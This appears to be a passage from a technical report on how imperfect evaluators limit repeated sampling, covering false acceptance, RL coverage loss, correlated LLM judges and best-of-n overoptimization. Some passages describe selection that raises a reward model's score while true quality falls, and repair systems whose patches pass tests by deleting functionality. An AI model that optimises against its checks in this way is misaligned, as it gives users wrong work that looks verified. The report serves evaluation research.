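More sampling makes this worse. The chance that the evaluator accepts at least one of N wrong candidates is 1 − (1 − f)<sup>N</sup>. With f = 0.001, that is 0.8% for 8 candidates and 99.3% for 5,000. If 20% of tasks are blind spots, coverage can never exceed 80%, but a system that draws 5,000 candidates per task will return an accepted answer on almost every task. Anyone who counted acceptances would see the success rate climb towards 100% and conclude there were no blind spots.

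A late first acceptance gives some warning that the accepted candidate may be wrong. Suppose half the tasks have p = 0.2 and the other half have p = 0, and the evaluator accepts every correct candidate and 0.1% of wrong ones. If the evaluator accepts the first candidate, that candidate is correct with probability 99%. If the first acceptance comes on the 25th try, the probability falls to 48%, and on the 50th to 0.4%, because a solvable task would almost certainly have produced an acceptance earlier. Real solve rates vary continuously, so some late acceptances are correct solutions to hard tasks, but they still deserve more scrutiny than early ones.

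A second evaluator helps only if it makes different errors. Iyengar reports that a third of wrong answers on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, were marked correct by at least six of eight language model judges. Another precaution is to include some tasks known to have no solution. Any acceptance on those is an error, so they measure false acceptance directly, at least for tasks of that kind.

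### Reinforcement learning and coverage

Training can also create blind spots. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems, an automatic evaluator marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This usually raises the average solve rate. But making some solutions more likely makes others less likely, including rare ones that might have been correct.

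Suppose that for 85% of problems, each sample from a base model has a 5% chance of being correct. Training raises this chance to 50% for 70% of all problems, but the trained model never solves the other 30%. The base model never solves the 15% outside its range. With one sample per problem, the trained model solves 35% of problems and the base model about 4%. The base model overtakes it at 34 samples, and at 100 it covers 84% of problems against the trained model's 70%. A system with an exact evaluator and a large sampling budget would do better with the base model.

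Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this kind of reversal in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems with one sample, but their base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 samples. In a separate training run, the solve rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while coverage at 256 samples fell. On AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, a base model could solve nearly all the problems that its trained version could.

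Yue and colleagues also tested whether the trained model's coverage was lower only because its outputs had become too repetitive. When they raised its sampling temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's, its coverage improved slightly but remained lower. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written solutions, produced higher coverage than the distilled model's base at every number of samples tested, presumably because the stronger model supplied solutions that the base model would rarely or never have found.

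*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) argues that coverage at large k confuses capability with lucky guessing, especially when there are few possible answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniformly random guessing would reach 64% coverage with 1,024 samples. But the results of Yue and colleagues do not seem to depend mainly on guessing. They read the solutions to the 25 hardest grade-school problems that the base model solved, and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. The same reversal appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

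Wen and colleagues proposed a stricter measure that counts a correct answer only if a language model judges the reasoning behind it to be sound. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) audited this measure by inserting errors into solutions. The measure is close to ordinary coverage when most answers are right. The average difference was 19.7 points for an older generation of models and 4.1 for a newer one, so the measure adds little to the comparison for strong models.

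Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that coverage falls but dispute what the fall means. They argue that training wastes effort on problems the model can already solve. Their model made eight attempts at each training problem. If one attempt succeeds, the estimated success probability p is 1/8, and 256 samples would almost certainly include a solution. Coverage at k samples rises at a rate of k(1 − p)<sup>k−1</sup> per unit of p, which for k = 256 is 256 at p = 0 and about 4 × 10<sup>−13</sup> at p = 1/8. Training on such problems continues anyway and makes the model's outputs less varied. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training data, the average solve rate on two benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, but coverage at 256 samples fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

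Chen and colleagues then looked at individual problems. The base model failed all 256 attempts on 265 of the 976 problems outside the training set. After training, the model solved 38 of those 265 at least once, but it no longer solved 152 of the other 711. Total coverage can therefore fall even when the model solves some new problems.

The losses are better established than the gains. If training had changed nothing, chance would have produced about as many gains as losses, so 152 losses against 38 gains indicates a real decline. Most of the gained problems were solved very few times. One success in 256 attempts after none in 256 is weak evidence of a gain, because the success was equally likely to fall in either batch if training had no effect. Five successes would all fall in the later batch by chance only 3% of the time, but just 3 of the 38 gained problems had that many, compared with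 32 of the 152 lost ones. With hundreds of problems, chance could account for some of those three.

Their stronger evidence comes from training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, which raised coverage at 256 samples above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Such problems are not necessarily blind spots, since one that 256 samples would solve with 99% probability still has an 87% chance of failing eight times in a row. Because these problems supply no correct attempts to reward, training can only make the observed mistakes less likely, which leaves more probability for everything else. A refined version of the method matched or slightly exceeded the base model's coverage on three benchmarks and raised it from 53.3% to 63.3% on AIME 2025, a gain of three problems out of 30. The experiments used one 7-billion-parameter model and a single run per method. They suggest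 that the usual loss of coverage is avoidable, but give less support to the idea that training greatly extends what a model can solve.

Other results from 2026 mostly fit the view that training makes existing solutions more likely. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems on which a small model's single most likely answer was correct only after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples, but its average solve rate on them was already 23.5%, so they are weak evidence about problems near its limit. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), training made models much better at recalling facts with up to 64 samples, but the gap narrowed as the number of samples approached 256. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training raised the solve rate of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points and lowered its coverage at 64 samples from 66.7% to 63.3%. That drop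 amounts to one problem in 30, though the book calls it decisive.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) shows that most of the accuracy gain is possible without the loss of variety. The trained model's preferred next token (a word or part of a word) differed from the base model's at about 4% of positions. Using the trained model's choice at those positions and sampling from the base model everywhere else recovered 90.5% of the gain. This combination also had higher coverage at 256 samples than the trained model.

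Some training does increase coverage. *Ring-Zero* (2026), on training models of up to a trillion parameters, reports that coverage at 1,024 samples rose early in training and then levelled off, while the solve rate kept improving. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) used repeated sampling to find problems near a model's limit, gave the model a teacher's guidance on those problems, and then applied reinforcement learning. Coverage at 256 samples rose for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. This result agrees with what Yue and colleagues found for distillation, since the teacher supplied outside help.

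A more informative evaluator can also help. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a small model had about a 0.5% chance of producing a particular string, and rewarding only exact matches failed to teach the model to produce it. Rewarding strings close to the target raised the chance to nearly 50%. A system that can draw a thousand samples would usually find the string at the original 0.5% rate, but that rate was too low for training that rewarded only exact matches.

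Yue and colleagues suggested that agents, which act over many turns and see the results, might learn more than models that answer in one go. In *KARL* (2026), a trained agent's best score in two attempts exceeded the base model's best in 16. This is strong evidence of improvement, but the base model might still overtake the agent with more attempts, since base models in the earlier experiments often needed tens or hundreds of samples to catch up. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that trained agents stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew, including on Terminal-Bench, a set of realistic command-line tasks. The lead shrank, vanished or reversed when the agents had fewer turns per attempt.

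## False acceptances and the limit they set

When an evaluator accepts some wrong candidates, drawing more samples produces more false acceptances as well as more correct candidates. This limits how often a system can succeed, even if its coverage reaches 100%.

### Returning the first accepted candidate

Suppose a system draws candidates one at a time and returns the first that the evaluator accepts. A candidate is correct and wins acceptance with probability a = τp. The evaluator accepts a candidate of either kind with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). For the system to return a correct answer on try i, the evaluator must reject the first i − 1 candidates, which has probability (1 − s)<sup>i−1</sup>, and the next one must be both correct and accepted. Adding up a(1 − s)<sup>i−1</sup> over N tries gives

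success = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)<sup>N</sup>).

The factor in brackets is the chance that the evaluator accepts a candidate within N tries, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The factor a/s is the precision of acceptance. It does not depend on N, so the chance of success can never exceed it.

If a generator has p = 0.001 and the evaluator accepts every correct candidate and one wrong candidate in a thousand, then a = 0.001 and s is almost exactly 0.002. About half of the accepted answers are therefore wrong, no matter how many samples the system draws.

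| Samples | Coverage | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 43% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 50% |

At 100 samples the false acceptances hardly matter. Iyengar proves that they lower the success rate by at most Nf compared with an evaluator that has the same τ and never accepts a wrong candidate. A system that draws few samples can therefore treat a decent evaluator as nearly perfect, but false acceptances start to matter as N approaches 1/f.

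The same formula holds if the system draws all N candidates and returns a random accepted one. Iyengar proves this by assigning each candidate a random arrival time, so that picking a random accepted candidate is the same as picking the earliest accepted one. Further sampling on a task after the first acceptance is therefore wasted unless the system can compare accepted candidates, for instance by a score. In simulations based on programming contest problems, stopping at the first acceptance solved about as many tasks as a fixed plan and used 5–25% less of the budget.

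Other selection rules can also level off far below coverage. On the MATH problems where Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 98% coverage, its most common answer was correct only about 43% of the time.

### How strict the evaluator must be

Suppose the share of accepted answers that are wrong must not exceed δ. That share is f(1 − p)/s, and solving for f gives

f ≤ τpδ/((1 − p)(1 − δ)).

The table shows the highest tolerable f for δ = 1%, if the evaluator accepts every correct candidate.

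| Solve rate p | Highest tolerable f |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 1 in 100 |
| 10% | about 1 in 900 |
| 1% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 100 million |

When p is small, a generator that is ten times cruder needs an evaluator with a false acceptance rate ten times lower. Drawing the extra samples is often easy, but making the evaluator that much stricter may be difficult or impossible, and the lower rate is also hard to confirm. By the 3/N rule, showing with 95% confidence that f is below 1 in 100,000 requires testing the evaluator on about 300,000 wrong candidates without it accepting any.

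The odds that an accepted answer is correct are p/(1 − p) multiplied by τ/f. A stricter evaluator therefore improves precision only if it lowers f by a larger factor than it lowers τ. For example, one that accepts half as many correct candidates and a tenth as many wrong ones improves the odds fivefold. The search also takes longer, because the first acceptance takes 1/s tries on average and a stricter evaluator lowers s.

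Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) reach the same ceiling from a more general theory in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*. They describe selection as moving probability from the generator's usual answers towards correct ones, and they limit how far a system may move it. On average, an answer the system returns may be at most β times as likely as it would be straight from the generator. (They call this limit "coverage", a term this report uses differently.) Returning the first accepted candidate makes every acceptable answer 1/s times as likely, so it breaks the limit whenever β is below 1/s. For these tighter limits, they designed samplers that deliberately return some rejected candidates.

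They then compare a system's success with the best success that the limit allows, and find three regimes:

- When the limit is tight, the shortfall grows roughly with the square root of β, because loosening the limit raises the best possible success faster than a system with a flawed evaluator can follow.
- In a middle range, the shortfall shrinks if the evaluator is informative and accepts fewer candidates than are correct. If it accepts more than are correct, loosening the limit doesn't help.
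- Once β exceeds both 1/p and 1/s, the shortfall stays at (1 − p)(1 − pJ/s), where J = τ − f is a standard measure of a test's accuracy called Youden's index.

Substituting for s turns the last expression into f(1 − p)/s, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The theory therefore matches the simple formula when a system need not stay close to its generator, and extends it to cases where the system must. It also shows why J alone is a poor guide with a crude generator. An evaluator with τ = 1 and f = 0.001 has J = 0.999 at any p, but its precision is 99.9% when p is 0.5 and 50% when p is 0.001.

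### Weak models with weak tests

In 2024 Stroebl and colleagues used this ceiling to ask whether enough sampling could make a weak model match a strong one. They tested models on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming problems with only a few tests per task. Other researchers had written much larger test suites for the same tasks, called HumanEval+ and MBPP+. The original tests served as the evaluator, and the larger suites served as the standard for correctness. The experiment used at least 200 programs per task and model on HumanEval+, and 50 on MBPP+.

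Among programs that passed the original tests, the share that were correct was lower for weaker models. For several of these models, that share was below GPT-4o's single-attempt success rate, so they could not match GPT-4o by resampling with these tests, even with unlimited attempts.

Many of the wrong programs had ordinary bugs that the original tests missed. One task asked for the positive numbers in a list, and a model's program also rounded them down to integers. The tests didn't catch this because they contained only integers. Another program sorted a list of number words but dropped the duplicates. Precision was below 90% on 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, and the gap between weak and strong models was wider on those tasks. The ceiling thus depends on both the model and the test suite, and better tests would raise it.

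Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many tries are worthwhile when a wrong answer does harm. They gave a correct answer a value of 1, a wrong one a negative value, and no answer a value of 0. On a single task, every new try has the same expected value, so if one try is worthwhile, so is the next. This no longer holds across many tasks, because an answer accepted only after many tries is more likely to be wrong.

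Their simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval shows how quickly the risk rises. In the model, 58% of tasks are easy, with a solve rate of 87%, and 42% are hard, with a solve rate of 13%. The evaluator accepts every correct program and a quarter of wrong ones. The first accepted answer is correct 84% of the time if it comes on the first try, 58% if it comes on the second, and 42% if it comes on the third. A system should therefore stop after two tries if a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, and after one try if it does twice as much. If the harm is more than about five times the good, the system should not attempt the tasks at all.

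In the measured data, when the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of tries was at most five for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models, even with free computation. At lower penalties, the results varied more between models. The Code Llama models' share of wrong answers rose only slowly with the number of tries, which made many more tries worthwhile. Stroebl and colleagues found no explanation for the difference.

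*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematics. Human experts rechecked accepted answers and found a larger share of errors on problems that had needed more attempts, while language model judges underestimated the evaluator's errors. The paper also approximates the chance that an accepted answer is wrong. If each candidate is correct with probability p, and the evaluator accepts a wrong one with probability f, then a fraction f(1 − p) of all candidates are wrong but accepted. If acceptance takes about N tries, the evaluator accepts roughly one candidate in N, so the chance that an accepted answer is wrong is about Nf(1 − p). With f = 0.001 and a small p, that chance reaches 50% at around 500 tries.

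### Stronger generators and less visible errors

Iyengar reanalysed the HumanEval programs that Stroebl and colleagues released and found that the false positive rate rises with a model's ability. It was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% for GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the ranking by false positive rate almost matched the ranking by solve rate, with a correlation of 0.97. MBPP+ and CodeContests showed the same ordering. Iyengar presents this as a replication, although Stroebl and colleagues had reported that *weaker* models produce more false positives.

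Both findings are right. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, while Iyengar measured f, the share of wrong programs that pass. Suppose the weak model solves 10% of tasks and the strong one 85%, and each writes 1,000 programs that face the same tests:

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs, all accepted | 100 | 850 |
| Wrong programs | 900 | 150 |
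| Chance that a wrong program passes (f) | 1.5% | 31% |
| Wrong programs accepted | about 14 | about 47 |
| Share of accepted programs that are wrong | 12% | 5% |

Here the improvement in p outweighs the rise in f, but it won't always. If a better generator raises p from 50% to 60%, the odds that a candidate is correct rise by half. If f rises by more than half and τ stays the same, the accepted answers become less reliable.

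Part of the rise in f could come from the tasks, since a strong model makes most of its mistakes on hard problems. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, controlled for this. They used 15 language models both as generators and as judges that reason about a solution before giving a verdict, and compared error detection only on problems that every generator had answered wrongly at least once. On mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B, so f rose from 32% to 83%. The examples they examined suggest this happens because a strong model tends to carry an early mistake through a consistent argument, while a weak model's solution often contradicts itself.

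Problem difficulty mainly affected τ. Judges often seemed to work out their own answer and compare it with the candidate's. On hard problems their own answer was more often wrong, which led them to reject correct solutions.

Zhou and colleagues also report that a judge can remove most of a weak model's disadvantage. With GPT-4o as the judge, the gap between Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B shrank by 75.5%, from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5. The smaller model was still behind, so this result does not contradict the claim that weak models cannot catch up. The 75.5% figure comes from 181 mathematics problems in one band of difficulty, which the models solved 70–80% of the time on average. Over whole subject areas, the gap shrank by more than 30% for most pairs of models.

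These figures give the share of correct answers among those the judge accepted out of 64. If the judge accepted none, a random answer was counted. This share is therefore close to the precision ceiling. The judge raised this ceiling more for the weaker model, which made more mistakes and more obvious ones. Stroebl and colleagues instead compared a weak model's accepted answers with a strong model's single unchecked attempt, and which of those is better depends on the evaluator.

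For evaluators that give scores, Iyengar found that setting the passing score separately for each generator can remove the effect. With a fixed passing score, 16 of 19 reward models accepted wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B more often than wrong answers from the 8B version. When Iyengar set the score so that 90% of each generator's correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did, which is what chance would produce. The stronger model's answers had scored higher whether right or wrong. Pass-or-fail tests have no such setting to adjust, so f has to be measured again whenever the generator changes.

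### Program repair

Automatic program repair provides older and unusually complete evidence, because researchers could search the candidates for correct answers that the system had missed. SPR and Prophet, two repair systems from MIT, started from a faulty program and its test suite. They identified the statements most likely to be at fault, and their generators enumerated small edits to those statements, such as adding a condition or replacing a variable. SPR ordered the candidate patches by hand-written rules, and Prophet by a statistical model trained on human-written patches. Each system returned the first patch that passed every test.

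In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, Long and Rinard (2016) studied both systems on 69 real defects in eight large open-source programs. They built 16 search spaces for each defect by varying how many statements and what kinds of edit the systems considered. For 45 of the 69 defects, none of the spaces contained a correct patch, so no evaluator could have selected one. Of the other 24, 15 had at most one correct patch in any space, and none had more than four.

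In the parts of the search spaces that the systems explored, wrong patches that passed all the tests typically outnumbered correct patches by hundreds to one, and sometimes by a thousand to one. The PHP interpreter was the exception. It had 8,471 tests, more than ten times as many as any other program, and its ratio was typically in the tens. For three PHP defects, every patch that passed was correct.

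Enlarging the search space made the results worse. The table shows what happened to the defects for which Prophet's space contained a correct patch.

| Search space | Defects with a correct patch | Correct patch passed first | Wrong patch passed first | Nothing passed within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| Standard, with more kinds of condition | 19 | 11 | 8 | 0 |
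| Largest | 24 | 6 | 11 | 7 |

The largest space contained correct patches for five more defects, but Prophet repaired nine fewer, partly because it ran out of time. In the middle row, the extra conditions added no correct patches for further defects, and Prophet did not run out of time on any of the 19, so all four lost repairs were due to false acceptance of wrong patches that passed before the correct one. SPR's correct repairs fell from 11 in the standard space to 7 in the largest.

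Prophet's 15 correct repairs out of 19 are surprisingly many, given how heavily wrong patches outnumbered correct ones among those that passed the tests. The success formula assumes that every candidate is equally likely to be correct. An ordered search can do better than the formula predicts if it tries likely candidates first, and Prophet's training on human patches gave it information that the tests lacked.

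GenProg, an earlier system whose search did no better than random, had no such help. Only 5 of the 110 GenProg patches that passed the tests were correct. Most of the 110 just deleted functionality, which often passes when few tests use the deleted code. Long and Rinard mention that adding at most two tests per defect eliminated all of GenProg's wrong patches. The system then produced its five correct patches and no patch for the other defects.

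The counts in this study are small, and 13 of the 24 repairable defects were in PHP, but the mechanism is general. Adding candidates to a search helps only if they include enough correct answers to outweigh the wrong ones the evaluator will accept.

### Asking more judges

When the evaluator is a language model, asking it several times and taking the majority verdict can lower f, but only if its errors on a given answer vary from call to call. Suppose each call accepts a wrong answer with probability 20%. If the calls err independently, a majority of nine accepts only about 2% of wrong answers. If the evaluator instead accepts the same fifth of wrong answers every time and always rejects the rest, the majority accepts 20% of wrong answers however many calls are made.

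Repeated calls can even lower precision. Iyengar gives each candidate its own chance of being accepted on a single call. A majority vote pushes chances above one half towards 1 and chances below one half towards 0. Suppose 60% of wrong answers each have a 75% chance of being accepted on a single call, and the other 40% have a 5% chance. A single call accepts 47% of wrong answers, but a majority vote over many calls accepts 60%. If the judge accepts 90% of correct answers either way and p is 0.4, the precision ceiling falls from 56% to 50%. In general, extra calls lower the ceiling exactly when they raise the ratio of f to τ.

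Iyengar tested this with eight language model judges, sending each call to one of them at random. On MATH-500, where many wrong answers convinced most of the judges, making nine calls instead of one raised f from 50.7% to 53.4% and τ from 93.1% to 95.5%. The share of problems solved barely changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the extra calls reduced acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised acceptance of correct answers by 7%. With 64 samples per question, success rose by 4.8 points. The value of extra calls therefore depends on the task, and measuring it requires a small labelled sample.

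Using judges from different companies does not make their errors independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct label for each of the 1,000 pairs. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such pairs would have been less than one. When the models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of the same accuracy.

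Kohli summarises this with a formula from survey statistics. If k judges have an average correlation ρ between their errors, they carry about as much information as k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges. For nine judges and ρ = 0.39, that is 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar judges could not raise the figure above 1/ρ, or 2.6. Some of the sentence pairs were ambiguous and people also disagreed about them, but in Kohli's analysis, difficulty as measured by human disagreement explained at most about a third of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

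More accurate judges can share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. Suppose two judges each accept 10% of wrong answers, and a system requires both to agree before it accepts an answer. About 6% of wrong answers would get through if the judges' errors had a correlation of 0.56, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

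Adding five weaker open models to a panel of six frontier models raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the six alone, but the three models from different companies reached 93.3% by themselves. An independent judge is of limited use if it is often wrong, and Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number measures how much information the votes contain and doesn't predict how accurate a majority will be.

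### Dividing a budget between samples and checks

Iyengar's method, SPLIT, uses the success formula to decide how to divide a fixed budget among more samples, a second generator and extra judge calls. It starts with a pilot on a set of tasks, typically with 8 to 64 samples per task, and records both the correct verdict and the evaluator's verdict on each sample. From the pilot, it estimates how p, τ and f vary between tasks, how often two generators fail on the same tasks, and how often repeated judge calls repeat an error. It then calculates the expected success of every plan within the budget and picks the best.

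On tasks outside the pilot, some version of SPLIT came within 0.8 percentage points of the best plan in hindsight in every setting. Each fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. Always using the strongest model lost about 12 points on MATH, because the smallest budgets did not cover even one sample from Llama-3-70B. Three samples from the 8B model used less of the budget than one from the 70B model and solved 36% of the problems.

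Sometimes it is best not to check at all. A software agent given one attempt at each issue in SWE-bench Verified solved 32.5% of the issues. Discarding patches that a language model judge scored below 0.5 reduced this to 25.1%. The formula predicts a loss because success with N = 1 is τp, so an evaluator cannot raise it and lowers it by rejecting correct answers. This assumes a wrong patch is no worse than no patch. SPLIT used no check for one attempt, a lenient check for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

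The gains over a sensible fixed rule are often small. The 12-point loss came from an experiment with a simulated evaluator. With real tests on programming contest problems, SPLIT beat always using the strongest model by only 0.3 points on average, which could be chance. But ignoring the correlation between errors made SPLIT's plans worse in most comparisons, raising the loss on MATH from 0.5 to 1.7 points. The method depends on a pilot that uses the same generator as the final system.

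## Picking the highest score

With a fixed pass mark, τ and f stay the same however many candidates a system draws, and together with the solve rate they set a ceiling on success. Best-of-n instead returns the highest-scoring of n candidates, so the score needed to win rises with n. The winner of 10 draws typically comes from roughly the top tenth of the generator's answers by score, and the winner of 1,000 from the top thousandth. The winner's correctness therefore depends on the evaluator's errors among the top-scoring answers, which hardly affect its average accuracy because those answers are so few.

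### A pass mark that rises with n

The effect has an exact formula, which Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use to study when best-of-n goes wrong. Rank all the answers a generator might give to a question by score. Let u be the share of answers that score below a given one, and let Q(u) be the chance that an answer at that rank is correct. The highest of n draws has a rank below u with probability u<sup>n</sup>, because all n must fall below u. Its density is therefore nu<sup>n−1</sup>, and best-of-n returns a correct answer with probability

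V(n) = ∫ Q(u) nu<sup>n−1</sup> du, taken from 0 to 1.

At n = 64, about half of the weight in this average lies above the 99th percentile of scores.

Suppose 20% of answers scoring below the median are correct, 80% of those between the median and the 99th percentile, and only 10% of those in the top 1%. A single draw is correct 49% of the time. Best-of-8 raises this to 74%, but best-of-64 gives 47% and best-of-512 gives 10%. Testing the evaluator on typical answers would barely reveal the fault, because it affects one answer in a hundred.

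An extra candidate changes the outcome only if it outscores the current leader. Gui and colleagues use this to prove that V has no more turning points than Q, so accuracy can rise and then fall only if Q does. They also show that a test at small n reveals little about large n. If two evaluators differ only in how they score the top share δ of answers, their success rates differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)<sup>n</sup>. For δ = 1/10,000, that limit is 0.3 percentage points at n = 32 and 63 points at n = 10,000.

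Whether Q falls at the top depends on the evaluator's errors. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, very large ones are so rare that an extreme score is still evidence of a good answer, and accuracy keeps improving with n. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme ones are much more common than under a normal distribution, an extreme score most likely comes from an extreme error and is almost unrelated to quality. At very large n, best-of-n then does no better than a random draw. If the errors are largest for bad answers, it can do worse than a random draw, even when the errors are normal.

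### Distance from the generator

Researchers often measure how hard a system selects by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its outputs and the generator's. This is the average, over the answers the system returns, of the logarithm of how many times likelier selection made them. Best-of-n makes an answer at rank u likelier by a factor of nu<sup>n−1</sup>, and the average of log u for the winner is −1/n. The divergence is therefore

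log n − (n − 1)/n.

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Best-of-16 moves 1.8 nats from the generator, best-of-1,000 moves 5.9, and best-of-60,000 moves 10.0. Going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 can therefore add only about 4 nats.

The formula assumes that no two candidates tie. When a generator repeats its answers, the true divergence can be much smaller. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives a bound from the fact that best-of-n cannot return an answer more often than it appears among the n draws. If a generator splits its probability evenly between two answers, the divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is.

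This measure became standard through *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), an OpenAI study. Overoptimization occurs when harder selection raises the evaluator's score while true quality falls. The study needed far more judgements of quality than people could affordably supply, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as the standard of true quality. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. Best-of-n then picked the answer that a small model scored highest, and the gold model scored that answer.

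The gold score rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold score closely followed d(α − βd), where α and β are constants that depend on the small model. This curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β, where the divergence is four times its value at the peak. If the gain peaks at 2 nats (n ≈ 19), it is therefore gone by 8 nats (n ≈ 8,100). Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

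They also noted that ordinary noise cannot explain the fall. If the small model's score were the gold score plus independent normal noise, the expected gold gain would be a fixed fraction of the small model's gain, so it would never shrink. A stronger generator did not postpone the decline. Generators with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, and the larger one gained less from selection.

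Gao and colleagues found that more training data for the evaluator helped, but they found no clean rule for how much. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) provides one. If an evaluator learns from M comparisons and the system may diverge from the generator by K nats, the attainable gain grows roughly as the square root of K or log M, whichever is smaller. The log M limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about the rest, and the best of 2M normally distributed qualities grows only as the square root of log M. When log M is the smaller quantity, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles it and raises the attainable gain by about 41%. Selecting harder than the data support adds nothing and risks overoptimization. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000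 comparisons, the rule explained 97–99% of the variation in the gain.

### The highest correct score against the highest wrong score

When answers are simply right or wrong, best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring correct candidate outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) builds a theory on this comparison between about np correct candidates and n(1 − p) wrong ones, where p is the probability that a candidate is correct.

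At small n, typical scores matter most. Going from one candidate to two raises accuracy exactly when a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. At large n, only the upper tails of the score distributions for correct and wrong answers matter. Correct answers may have the advantage in typical scores, in the upper tails, in both, or in neither, so as n grows, accuracy may rise throughout, fall throughout, fall and then rise, or rise and then fall.

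Normal distributions show how the last case arises. The highest of m scores with mean μ and standard deviation σ is close to μ + σ√(2 log m). The mean enters once, but the standard deviation is multiplied by a factor that keeps growing. If wrong answers have a lower mean and a wider spread, correct answers therefore lead at first and wrong ones eventually overtake them. Setting the two maxima equal, and ignoring the difference between np and n(1 − p), gives a crossover near

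n* = exp((μ<sub>c</sub> − μ<sub>w</sub>)² / (2(σ<sub>w</sub> − σ<sub>c</sub>)²)),

where c stands for correct and w for wrong. With a mean gap of 1, n* is about 2,981 if the standard deviations differ by 0.25, and about 7 if they differ by 0.5. Doubling the difference in spread divides the exponent by four, so a modest change in the evaluator can move the crossover by orders of magnitude.

The crossover gives a rough scale for n, not its best value. The table shows the accuracy of best-of-n when half the candidates are correct, the scores of correct candidates have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of wrong candidates have mean 0.

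| Candidates | Wrong answers' standard deviation 1.25 (n* ≈ 2,981) | Wrong answers' standard deviation 1.5 (n* ≈ 7) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 73% | 63% |
| 100 | 73% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 67% | 21% |
| 10,000 | 58% | 6% |

In the first case, accuracy peaks at about 74% near n = 30, which is a hundredth of n*, and then declines slowly. In the second, it peaks at about 64% near n = 5.

A low solve rate reduces accuracy much further. In the first case, no score is more than about three times as likely to come from a correct answer as from a wrong one. If only 10% of candidates are correct, the odds that the winner is correct are at most about 3 × 1/9, so accuracy stays below about 25% at every n. Yano and colleagues give a version of the crossover equation that includes the solve rate, but including it made little difference to their stopping rule.

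Even when the evaluator favours correct answers among the highest scores, selection improves more slowly than coverage as candidates are added. On a single task with normally distributed scores, the chance that a wrong candidate gets the highest score falls as a power of n, the number of candidates, rather than exponentially.

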